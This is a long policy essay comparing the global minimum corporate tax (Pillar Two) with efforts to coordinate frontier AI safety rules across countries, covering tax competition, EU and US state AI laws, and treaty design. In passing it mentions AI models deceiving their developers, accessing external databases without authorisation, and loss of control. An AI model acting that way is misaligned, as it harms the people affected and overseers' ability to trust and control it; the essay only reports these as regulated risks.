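# What the global minimum tax teaches about coordinating AI safety standards across countries

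## The global minimum tax and the AI safety rules it is compared with

The global minimum tax is a set of matching national laws under which the largest multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. It is usually called Pillar Two because it is the second part of a wider reform of company taxation. The rules come from the Inclusive Framework, a group of 147 countries and territories hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

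AI safety rules face a similar difficulty because a few companies offer their models worldwide while each government legislates separately. Pillar Two is a useful comparison because governments agreed on a minimum tax rate, wrote it into their own laws without a treaty, and kept most of it in force after the United States refused to take part.

### How profit moves, and what Pillar Two does about it

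Countries tax each company separately, but a multinational is legally a group of companies, usually at least one per country, that buy from and sell to one another. The prices they charge each other determine where the group's profit is reported. Majorana (2026), in *How pillar two survived political shock*, traces the problem to the age of the tax system, whose foundations date back a century to the League of Nations and suit businesses with physical premises. The value of a large group now lies mainly in things like patents, software and brands, and a contract can move a patent to another country overnight, whereas moving a factory takes years.

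In an invented example, a group makes a profit of €100 million a year selling software in a country that taxes profit at 25%, so it pays €25 million. It then transfers the rights in the software to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, and the subsidiary charges the selling company €80 million a year to use them. The selling company now reports a profit of €20 million and pays €5 million, while the subsidiary reports €80 million and pays €4 million. The group's tax has fallen from €25 million to €9 million, although its customers and product are the same. Tax authorities check such internal prices, but unique software rarely has an outside price to compare them with.

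Pillar Two leaves the €80 million charge unchanged but adds to the 5% tax. The group works out its effective tax rate in each country (taxes paid there divided by profit there, both computed under the Pillar Two rules), and where the rate is below 15%, it owes top-up tax to make up the difference. In the example, the top-up tax is roughly €8 million. Shifting the profit still saves the group tax, since 15% is less than 25%, but only half as much as before.

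The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more. Three collecting rules, applied in a fixed order, settle which country gets the money:

- Under a domestic top-up tax (officially a QDMTT), the country where the low-taxed profit arises collects the difference itself, ahead of everyone else.
- Under the income inclusion rule (IIR), the parent company's country collects top-up tax on low-taxed subsidiaries abroad.
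- Under the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR), other countries where the group operates collect whatever top-up tax nobody else has collected.

No treaty obliges a country to enact these rules. The Inclusive Framework gave them the status of a "common approach", which means that no member has to adopt them, but those that adopt them apply them as agreed. Every member also accepts that others may apply the rules, including to its own companies.

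### From the first proposal to the American exemption

France and Germany brought the idea of a minimum tax into the OECD's negotiations in 2019. A detailed design followed in 2020, the year from which the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* dates the scheme. More than 135 countries and territories joined the plan in October 2021, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, and the OECD published the model rules, a template for national legislation, on 20 December 2021. The European Union adopted its directive in late 2022, and the United Kingdom legislated in 2023. The tax first applied in 2024. Companies and tax authorities needed time to catch up, and the first filings and exchanges of the standard return took place only in 2026.

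In January 2025 President Trump returned to office and issued an executive order stating that the deal had no legal force in the United States without Congress's approval. His administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the rules to American groups. The dispute ended in a compromise, the side-by-side exemption, which the Inclusive Framework published on 5 January 2026. It exempts groups based in a country with an approved tax system, so far only the United States, from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules everywhere. These groups still owe a domestic top-up tax in any country that charges one.

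Majorana sees the compromise as evidence that the scheme is flexible enough to last, but warns that India and China may ask for their own exemptions. Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, told the International Bar Association that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax". Both descriptions fit what happened, and neither observer thinks the tax is dead. The Inclusive Framework kept issuing guidance on the details through 2026, most recently in September.

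### AI safety requirements in December 2026

AI has no equivalent of the minimum tax's model rules. Governments have separately written a handful of laws and programmes that place different burdens on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

The European Union's rules are the broadest. Its AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider of such a model must keep documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency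 requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Most of these providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to address them.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a foreign developer that ignores the Act's requirements can lose access to the European market. The European Commission (2026) describes fines and withdrawals as a fallback for when its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies fall short.

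In the United States the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

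SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own precautions, rather than setting a required level of safety. The state can penalise a developer for departing from the framework it published. A tax law on the same pattern would let every company choose its own rate, as long as it announced the rate and paid it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. They see the law as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need, by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving public bodies the means to check what companies claim.

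How much evidence the law produces depends on its definitions, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into an outside company's database and hurt nobody would probably not count, although Singer and colleagues list unauthorised access to external databases among the dangers that became real in the law's first year.

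New York's RAISE Act borrows much of California's wording and the same two thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so being based elsewhere does not exempt a developer. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. That law is the first of the three to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though its audit and framework duties begin only in 2028.

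Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models in every state. The second view seems more accurate for the core duties. The three laws differ mostly in strictness, and a developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for a yearly audit will have done most of what all three require. California and New York may also each accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own. This is a small, domestic case of equivalence, the practice of accepting another authority's rules because they achieve the same result.

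So far the federal government has offered little for the states to accept. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify, and the order bars using its section on the framework to create a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not release it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

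Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and the government's conduct in June partly supports this. On 12 June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the developer Anthropic; access returned on 1 July. It also reportedly asked another developer, OpenAI, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). These episodes show that the government can delay or restrict access to a model when it wants to, but they do not amount to a standard that another country could copy or recognise, because nobody outside the arrangement can read its terms.

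China regulates AI services closely but has few binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk. Providers of generative AI must file their services with provincial offices of the internet regulator and their algorithms with its central office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Enforcement grew stricter during 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes largely to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risk, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. A general AI law is on the legislature's agenda, but no official draft has been published, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026).

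Chinese officials are nonetheless thinking about the most serious risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, a national standards committee, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and includes a scheme for managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework appears to be guidance, since Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version, from 2024, as a "toolbox" and not hard law, and the third keeps the same basic structure.

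### What the rules share

The United States and Europe come closest to having a common core of AI safety rules. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine texts: six American state bills (one of which California's governor had vetoed), the EU's code of practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the Seoul commitments, voluntary promises that 20 AI companies made in 2024. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the dangers of their models and take measures against those dangers. Many also include incident reporting.

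The rules differ in which models and harms they cover. The EU sets lower thresholds than the American states do, can designate smaller models individually, and counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks. Outside audits are contested everywhere, and legislators in California and New York included them in drafts and then removed them.

CSIS calls the overlap an "emerging global baseline". The word "global" overstates its reach, since the comparison does not include China, and none of the Chinese measures described above requires a developer to publish a safety framework. The overlap also came about through imitation. New York and Illinois followed California's example, and the successful state bills largely mirror what the companies were already doing. No government has promised another that it will keep its law, or committed to act if another country has no such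 law. The AI Act binds all EU member states, but there is no binding international minimum for frontier developers beyond the EU.

### How to tell whether a tax mechanism carries over

Governments designed Pillar Two for tax, and its mechanisms may fail for AI safety for reasons that a loose analogy hides. Finding out means asking, for each mechanism, what makes it work for tax and whether that condition holds for AI.

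The top-up tax from the software example shows how the test works. An outsider must be able to supply exactly what is missing, and in this case it can, because one euro of tax can replace another. If the low-tax country leaves €8 million uncollected, a second country can collect exactly that amount, and the company loses the advantage it had gained by going there. If a developer's home country never required it to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, another country would have to make up for the omission. It is not obvious that it could, or what it would need from the developer to try.

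Few published works compare the global minimum tax with AI safety rules directly, so most conclusions rest on reasoning about how each mechanism operates and are only as good as their premises. The conclusions may also differ across Pillar Two, because one part may depend on something peculiar to tax and another only on a company wanting to sell in many countries, as frontier AI developers also do.

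## Why countries undercut each other, in tax and in AI safety rules

Pillar Two is a response to tax competition, in which governments lower their taxes to draw profit or investment away from one another. Governments could similarly weaken AI safety rules to attract or keep developers. Whether they do depends on what a country gains from lax rules and on who suffers the consequences.

### How tax competition works

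Suppose that companies in each of two countries earn €100 billion a year, and that both countries tax profit at 30%, so each collects €30 billion. One cuts its rate to 25%, and €30 billion of profit moves there from the other. It now collects €32.5 billion (25% of €130 billion), while its neighbour's revenue falls to €21 billion. The neighbour can win the profit back by cutting its own rate to 25%. Both then collect €25 billion, less than they did at the start, and a further cut would again raise revenue for whichever country made it first.

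Small countries have the most to gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates. A country whose own companies earn only €5 billion gives up €1 billion in tax by cutting its rate from 30% to 10%. If the cut attracts €30 billion of foreign profit, the country collects €3 billion in tax on it. This helps explain why so many tax havens are small.

The average corporate tax rate fell from 40.18% in 1980 to 23.58% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. Of the 145 countries and territories in the OECD's 2025 data, 114 had a lower rate than in 2000 and 16 had a higher one. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), which covers a different set of countries from the Tax Foundation, puts the average at 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. The decline stopped before governments agreed on Pillar Two in 2021. Some governments may have expected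 a minimum tax, since negotiations began in 2019, but the tax itself cannot explain a pause that started four years before it applied.

### Paper profits and real investment

A country may cut its tax rate to attract real investment, such as a factory and its jobs, or to attract profits that companies shift only on paper, like the software income in the earlier example. Keen and Konrad note in *The theory of international tax competition and coordination* that the earliest economic models dealt mainly with real investment. In *Ending the Race to the Bottom*, Stiglitz, Tucker and Zucman (2021) describe how profits cross the border when one country raises its tax and a neighbour cuts its own, even if no productive activity moves. The economist Naitram attributes the fall in rates to competition for both, but argues that tax havens do not compete for real investment.

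Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate the paper profits by comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones. In Ireland in 2015, local companies made about €0.50 of profit for every euro of wages, while foreign-owned companies reported about €8. The method assumes that without profit shifting both groups would have the local ratio, and counts the excess as shifted. A foreign-owned company with a wage bill of €10 million and a profit of €80 million would thus have shifted about €75 million into Ireland.

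By this measure, multinationals shifted $1,038 billion of profit to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profit they reported outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975. The lost tax equalled 7.6% of the world's corporate tax revenue, but the United Kingdom lost 23% of its corporate tax revenue and the United States lost 7%.

These are rough estimates. For the years before 2015, Gidron and colleagues assume that American companies always accounted for about half of the total, and the Tax Foundation warns that academics still disagree about the extent of profit shifting. Shifting peaked just before 2018, when an American reform cut the US rate from 35% to 21% and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. American multinationals then reduced the share of foreign profit they reported in havens from more than 50% to 41%, while other companies raised theirs from 27% to 31%. The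 timing suggests that a large country can do a good deal about its own companies without waiting for an agreement, though it does not prove that the reform caused the change.

Competition for real investment is harder to demonstrate. A company deciding whether to expand should care about the tax rate on the additional investment, which economists call the effective marginal rate. Cui (2023), in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, reviews the statistical studies and finds no evidence that countries compete on this rate. Some studies find that countries respond to one another's headline rates, but Cui points out that governments may be copying a fashionable idea rather than competing for capital. Value added tax spread around the world in the same decades, and nobody thinks countries adopted it to attract capital.

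A study by Devereux and colleagues, which Cui discusses, tried to distinguish copying from competition. It found that 21 OECD countries responded to each other's headline rates between 1982 and 1999, but only once they had removed their controls on moving capital abroad. Countries can copy each other whether or not capital can move, so this result favours competition. A later study covering 1995 to 2014 makes that conclusion less certain, since it found no such response among EU countries in the later part of the period, although their rates kept falling. The evidence that countries compete for paper profits is therefore better than the evidence that they compete for factories.

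### Whether tax competition does harm

Some economists think tax competition is good for the public. *The Tax Cartel*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), urges governments to abandon the global minimum tax. Its argument starts from economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 proposal that governments serve people better when people can leave. ICLE argues that companies can leave too, so a government that taxes heavily and spends badly will lose them. It adds that workers bear much of the corporate tax, and cites a German study in which each extra euro of tax reduced wages by about 51 cents.

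ICLE also denies there was a race to the bottom. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 47% in 1980 to 23% in 2023, yet revenue from the tax stayed between roughly 2.5% and 3.5% of GDP.

Gidron and colleagues explain the steady revenue differently. Corporate profits grew from 14% of world income in 1975 to 20% in 2023, but the share of profit that companies actually paid in tax fell by about a third, so revenue stayed flat relative to income. This seems the better reading of the figures, though ICLE is still right that rates stopped falling well above zero.

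Economists broadly agree that uncoordinated competition leaves tax rates inefficiently low and harms other countries, especially developing ones, according to *The perceived (un)fairness of the global minimum corporate tax rate* (de la Feria, 2024). De la Feria does not champion Pillar Two and expects many people to see it as unfair, which makes this account of the consensus more persuasive. A government deciding on a tax cut counts the revenue it will gain but ignores the revenue other countries will lose. Tiebout's argument does not answer this point, because competition may make governments less wasteful and still lead them to ignore the costs they impose abroad.

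### A two-country example for AI

An invented example can apply the same reasoning to AI. Countries A and B each choose strict or lax safety rules for frontier developers. If only one of them is lax, a developer moves there, and the lax country gains 3 while the strict one loses 3. If both make the same choice, the developer stays where it is. Each lax regime also adds an expected harm of 4 (the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability), split equally between the two countries.

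Suppose B is strict. If A is also strict, it ends up with 0. If A is lax, it gains 3 from the developer and bears 2 of the harm, for a total of 1. Now suppose B is lax. If A is strict, it loses the developer and bears half the harm from B's laxity, for a total of -5. If A is also lax, the developer stays and A bears half of a total harm of 8, for a total of -4. Laxity is better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries therefore choose lax rules and end up with -4 each, when they could each have had 0 by staying strict.

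The result changes if each lax regime adds a harm of 8 instead of 4:

| Choices | Outcome with a harm of 4 (A, B) | Outcome with a harm of 8 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A lax, B strict | 1, -5 | -1, -7 |
| A strict, B lax | -5, 1 | -7, -1 |
| Both lax | -4, -4 | -8, -8 |

If the harm is 8, A does better by being strict whether B is strict (0 against -1) or lax (-7 against -8). Neither country needs an agreement, because each protects itself by being strict.

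Countries race to loosen their safety rules when the gain from doing so exceeds the harm each expects to bear itself. In the example, the gain is 3 and a country bears half the harm, so the race happens whenever each lax regime adds less than 6 in harm. The race always leaves the two countries worse off combined, since the developer's move only transfers 3 from one to the other.

More countries make a race more likely. If a harm of 8 fell equally on eight countries, each would bear only 1, and a gain of 3 would again make lax rules worthwhile. As in tax, a small country can gain a lot from one company while people elsewhere bear most of the harm.

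This condition also helps identify which AI rules need international agreement. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas partly by whether harm crosses borders and whether companies can escape a rule by going elsewhere. It finds a strong case for common rules on testing models, monitoring incidents and managing risk, and a weaker or mixed case for rules on data privacy and reducing bias. A biased hiring system mostly hurts people in the country that permits it, so that country already has a reason to act.

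Companies face a similar choice. Drug makers compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines. All three mean that a company loses money on an unsafe product. AI developers faced few such pressures when that text was published.

### Signs of a race in AI rules, and signs against one

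Governments act on the gains and harms they believe in, and many politicians now talk as though light regulation brings large gains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) collects examples and describes the belief behind them, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Trump administration also pressed allies to regulate less. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended by arguing that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban would have ruled out the state laws on frontier developers, but Congress did not enact it.

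Europe has loosened some of its rules too. In July 2026, an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay is consistent with countries competing to loosen their rules, but a government may also postpone rules because companies and regulators are not ready for them. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and their enforcement began on schedule that summer, so the Act's rules for frontier developers became stricter in practice.

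Governments also compete for data centres, but mostly with tax breaks, land and electricity. This is ordinary competition for real investment. It is evidence that countries undercut each other on safety only if a government offers weaker safety rules to attract a developer. Even then, the developer would gain little while its largest markets still applied their own rules.

Abiri thinks governments have misjudged the stakes. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation does not last. Abiri also argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation makes a country less secure. On this view, the gain in the two-country example is smaller than 3 and the harm is larger than 4.

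The argument about short leads is less conclusive than it looks, because a government whose rival is only months behind may become more afraid of any rule that delays it by a month. The claim that regulation costs little also draws heavily on research into environmental rules, which may not predict how safety testing affects a frontier developer. Abiri's case is strongest on security, where a lax government exposes its own citizens as well as everyone else's.

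The main evidence against a race to the bottom is that the American and European frontier AI laws share a common core, and that New York and Illinois, which legislated after California, added to its duties instead of weakening them. If these states were competing for developers by offering weak rules, the later laws would have been weaker.

Similar laws do not rule out a race to the bottom, because tax rates also converged as they fell. According to the OECD, the number of countries and territories with a rate of at least 10% but below 30% rose from 40 in 2000 to 105 in 2025. The direction of change is more informative, and rules for frontier AI have become stricter, starting from almost nothing. However, this evidence omits the laws that governments decided not to pass for fear of losing developers, which nobody can count. Legislators in California and New York dropped requirements for outside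 audits, possibly for this reason.

The fear of falling behind has clearly influenced what politicians say and has delayed or threatened some rules. But it has not yet led one country after another to lower an existing standard, as happened in tax. According to Abiri's summary of *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect largely fragmented national rules with occasional harmonisation, and warn about races to the bottom.

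### What a developer can move

Governments compete fiercely on tax when what they are competing for moves easily, as paper profits do. Similarly, AI developers' ability to play countries off against each other depends on what they can move and what the law applies to.

A developer's legal headquarters is the easiest thing to move, since a group can put a new parent company in another country while its staff and computers stay where they are. This would be the closest equivalent to shifting profits on paper. It would let a developer avoid a safety law that applied only to companies based in the country it left, but it does little against laws like New York's and the EU's, which also apply to foreign developers.

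Training is harder to relocate. It needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and a new data centre takes time to build. But a developer that can rent computing power abroad could do its next training run there, avoiding a rule that applied only where training takes place. Staff are probably even harder to move, because a developer would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, and some would join a competitor instead.

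A developer that leaves a country cannot take its customers with it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if EU rules were too burdensome, but leaving would have meant giving up European sales, and OpenAI still operates there. A law that applies to sales therefore makes a developer choose between complying and losing the market, wherever it has its headquarters.

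The model itself is different from all of these. Cui argues that patents and software are not really mobile in the way a machine is, because a company can use them in many countries at once. The legal right to tax the income is what appears to move. A trained model is similar because it is a file that a developer can copy to another country in hours and run in both places. When a developer leaves a strict country, that country loses jobs, some tax revenue and its direct authority over the company, but it can still use the model.

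Copying also limits what sales rules can do. If a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, people in a strict country can obtain it without a sale. A developer may also use a dangerous model only for its own research and sell nothing, which leaves foreign regulators with no product to block. Developers of commercial models therefore have less scope to escape regulation than multinationals had to escape tax before Pillar Two, but sales rules can miss some of the most worrying activities because those need no customers.

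### One tax haven and one careless developer

The two problems differ mainly in how much damage a single holdout can do. Gidron and colleagues estimate that the world's tax havens together cost governments 7.6% of corporate tax revenue in 2023. If all but one haven closed and the remaining one took over the others' business, governments would lose about as much as before. In practice they would probably lose less, and they could make up for it with other taxes. A minimum tax that covers most countries therefore delivers most of its benefit.

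AI safety rules may not work this way. If a developer in one lax country released a model that helped someone start a pandemic, the disease would spread to countries with excellent rules, and no later payment would undo the deaths. Rules that covered nine out of ten developers might also remove less than nine-tenths of the danger, because the developer most eager to avoid precautions has the strongest reason to move to a country that does not require them.

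Lax countries also face different risks in the two cases. A tax haven benefits from the revenue that other countries lose and is not harmed by their loss, but a country that shelters a careless AI developer is exposed to the same disaster as everyone else. That gives it a reason of its own to be strict, provided that its government believes the danger is real and large enough to outweigh the benefits of hosting the developer.

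## Agreeing on common rules without a treaty

A common minimum stops countries undercutting each other only if enough of them adopt it. Governments usually make such commitments by treaty, which each country signs and then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. They chose the looser common approach for most of Pillar Two. Pillar One, the other half of the reform, needed a treaty and has never taken effect.

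### From a political statement to national law

Pillar Two became law in four stages. In October 2021 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed on a short political statement that set the rate and the revenue threshold. Two months later the OECD published the model rules, which it called "a precise template" for governments in an announcement republished by Modern Diplomacy (2021). An official commentary followed in March 2022, explaining what each rule should achieve and applying the rules to examples. National legislatures then passed their own laws, which other members review for consistency.

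The current edition of the commentary, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), includes the guidance that the Inclusive Framework issued between March 2022 and January 2026. When companies or tax authorities find a gap in the rules, members can agree on new guidance without renegotiating the original deal. A country whose law refers to the commentary can apply the guidance quickly, while others first have to amend their laws.

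Under the common approach, countries can choose whether to adopt the rules, but the 2021 statement (OECD, 2021) commits those that do to follow the model rules and later guidance. All members accept that others may apply the rules, including the order in which countries collect and any agreed safe harbours (tests that let a company skip the full calculation). A country with a 5% tax rate can therefore keep that rate and decline to legislate, but it has agreed not to object when a parent company's country collects the missing 10%.

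Members did not promise to keep the laws they passed, and no court can enforce the statement. The United States accepted in 2021 that other countries could apply the rules to American companies, but it still threatened retaliation in 2025. Governments can stop supporting the statement at any time, though the laws that other countries have already passed stay in force.

### Why Pillar One needed a treaty

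Pillar One would let countries tax very large companies that sell to their residents without having a physical presence there. Existing tax treaties, mostly between pairs of countries, generally prevent this. Mason (2021), in *The Fine Print on the Global Tax Deal*, gives the example of Facebook, which had more than 30 million users in France but would owe no tax on its profits there without a physical presence. About three dozen countries had responded with special taxes on digital companies, and the first Trump administration threatened tariffs on French wine and luxury goods in return. Pillar One was meant to replace these digital taxes.

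It covers groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. A quarter of the profit above that 10% would be taxable in the countries where the group's customers are, in proportion to sales. Suppose a group makes a profit of €10 billion on revenue of €40 billion. The first €4 billion of profit stays under the old rules, and a quarter of the remaining €6 billion, or €1.5 billion, becomes taxable in the customers' countries. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax €150 million of profit. Another country would have to stop taxing that €150 million, or the group would be taxed on it twice.

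A country can pass a law giving itself a new right to tax, but the law may breach its existing treaties, and it cannot make another country give up a competing claim. Pillar Two mostly avoids both problems because it taxes companies already within a country's jurisdiction, and only where the existing tax is below 15%.

The OECD published the Pillar One treaty in October 2023. KPMG's *OECD releases substantial documents on Amount A of Pillar 1* (2023) counted 53 articles and nine annexes, and reported an estimate that the treaty would reallocate the right to tax about $200 billion of profit a year. The treaty takes effect only if at least 30 countries ratify it and together hold at least 600 of 1,000 points, which an annex assigns to countries for the affected multinational groups based there. According to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*, the United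 States has 486 points. All the other countries together have 514, so the treaty cannot take effect without the United States. US ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could stop the treaty from taking effect anywhere.

The treaty has never come that far. In January 2025 the leaders of the negotiations reported that members still had not reached consensus, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Five years after agreeing on a solution, members are discussing the problem again, but with modest aims. In May 2026 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, said it expected the talks to reach a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In October members asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries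 Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

### Was the treaty the problem?

Governments do ratify tax treaties when they support the contents. An earlier convention from the OECD's project against tax avoidance had 90 ratifications by December 2025 and had changed more than 1,600 bilateral tax treaties, according to the OECD's *San Marino deposits first ratification instrument for multilateral convention* (2025). It mainly closed loopholes that most governments wanted closed. It also modifies each bilateral treaty separately, so two countries can update theirs regardless of what other countries do, and it took effect even though the United States never signed it.

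Still, treaties are slow, as one part of Pillar Two shows. The subject to tax rule lets a country tax certain payments to a related company abroad if the recipient's country taxes them at less than 9%. Because the rule changes existing tax treaties, it needs its own treaty, which was ready in late 2023. Nine countries had signed by September 2024, according to EY's *OECD holds signing ceremony for the STTR MLI* (2024). San Marino became the first to ratify it only in December 2025, when the parts of Pillar Two that rely on national laws had applied for almost two years. Weak incentives may explain some of the delay, since the rule mainly benefits developing countries, and the low-tax countries that have to accept it gain little by hurrying.

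The contents of Pillar One were a bigger obstacle than its legal form. Alan Cole, an economist at the Tax Foundation, argues in Bloomberg Government's *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* (2026) that Pillar One stalled because it enlarges one country's tax base by shrinking another's, and the countries whose base shrinks object. The United States had objections, and Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* notes that Brazil, Colombia and India also disagreed with parts of the text.

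The legal form did determine how much damage American opposition could do. When the United States turned against the whole deal in 2025, dozens of countries already had Pillar Two laws in force, and the dispute ended in an exemption. Pillar One had nothing in force. Even so, using a common approach instead of a treaty would probably not have saved Pillar One. Countries that act alone on this subject pass digital taxes, which led to the tariff threats that Pillar One was supposed to end.

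### Who writes the rules

The Inclusive Framework has 147 members, but the OECD, which hosts it and drafts its texts, has only 38. *Minimum Tax, Maximum Governance* (Christians, 2025) argues that rich countries kept control of the process. In 2015 more than 100 developing countries asked for a world tax body or for the United Nations to take over tax policy. OECD members refused, and within months the OECD created the Inclusive Framework and invited other countries to join "on an equal footing". Christians complains that nobody explained what the phrase meant in practice, such as who would choose the agenda.

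An early version of Pillar Two gave some taxes charged by the parent company's country priority over the domestic top-up tax, as the United States preferred. This would have sent more of the money to the countries where multinationals have their headquarters, which are mostly rich. The OECD later reversed the order, which shows that objections could change the rules, but Christians thinks the episode damaged trust.

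Four members (Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) declined to join the 2021 agreement. At the time, Mason thought the OECD had become a forum for far more countries than its own members. Later events favour Christians's account. In 2022 the UN General Assembly voted to begin talks on international tax cooperation, and in 2023 it set up a committee to draft the terms of a new convention.

Those talks are now in their sixth session, in Nairobi. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that supports the convention, describes the first week in *UN tax convention* (2025), a page it updates during the talks. The draft does not require countries to end harmful tax practices or avoid introducing new ones. African countries wanted the draft to promise to "adopt" measures rather than "explore" them, but Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change. Norway, the United Kingdom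 and Germany argued that an existing agreement already covers assistance between tax authorities. Ireland, speaking for the EU, wanted optional protocols and decisions by broad consensus.

European governments that once tried to prevent these talks now take an active part, partly because they trust the United States less. Cole still expects the talks to fail. The draft recognises taxing rights both for countries where companies produce and for countries where their customers are, but does not establish which right prevails. A larger forum can make the outcome fairer, but it does not remove the conflict over revenue that stopped Pillar One.

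### How long it took

The minimum tax first applied in 2024, eleven years after the OECD began its wider project against tax avoidance in 2013 and five years after the Franco-German proposal of 2019. It came just over two years after the political statement, although the plan in 2021 had been to start in 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly halfway between the statement and the first application of the tax. If governments began negotiating AI rules today, the rules would first apply at the end of 2031 if the process took five years, or 2037 if it took eleven. Some details, such as the computing thresholds in many AI rules, would need revising long before then. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a proposal to review these thresholds as often as every couple of months.

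The two-year figure, the most hopeful one for AI, leaves out the preparation. By October 2021 officials had spent years on a detailed design, and the OECD had staff who could turn a few pages of agreement into model rules in two months. AI negotiators could save some time by starting from the overlap that CSIS found between American and European rules, but they have no comparable international staff with a mandate to draft common rules.

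### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Several groups have tried to start an international process this year. In May OpenAI backed the creation of a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The article does not explain whether countries would have to follow the body's decisions.

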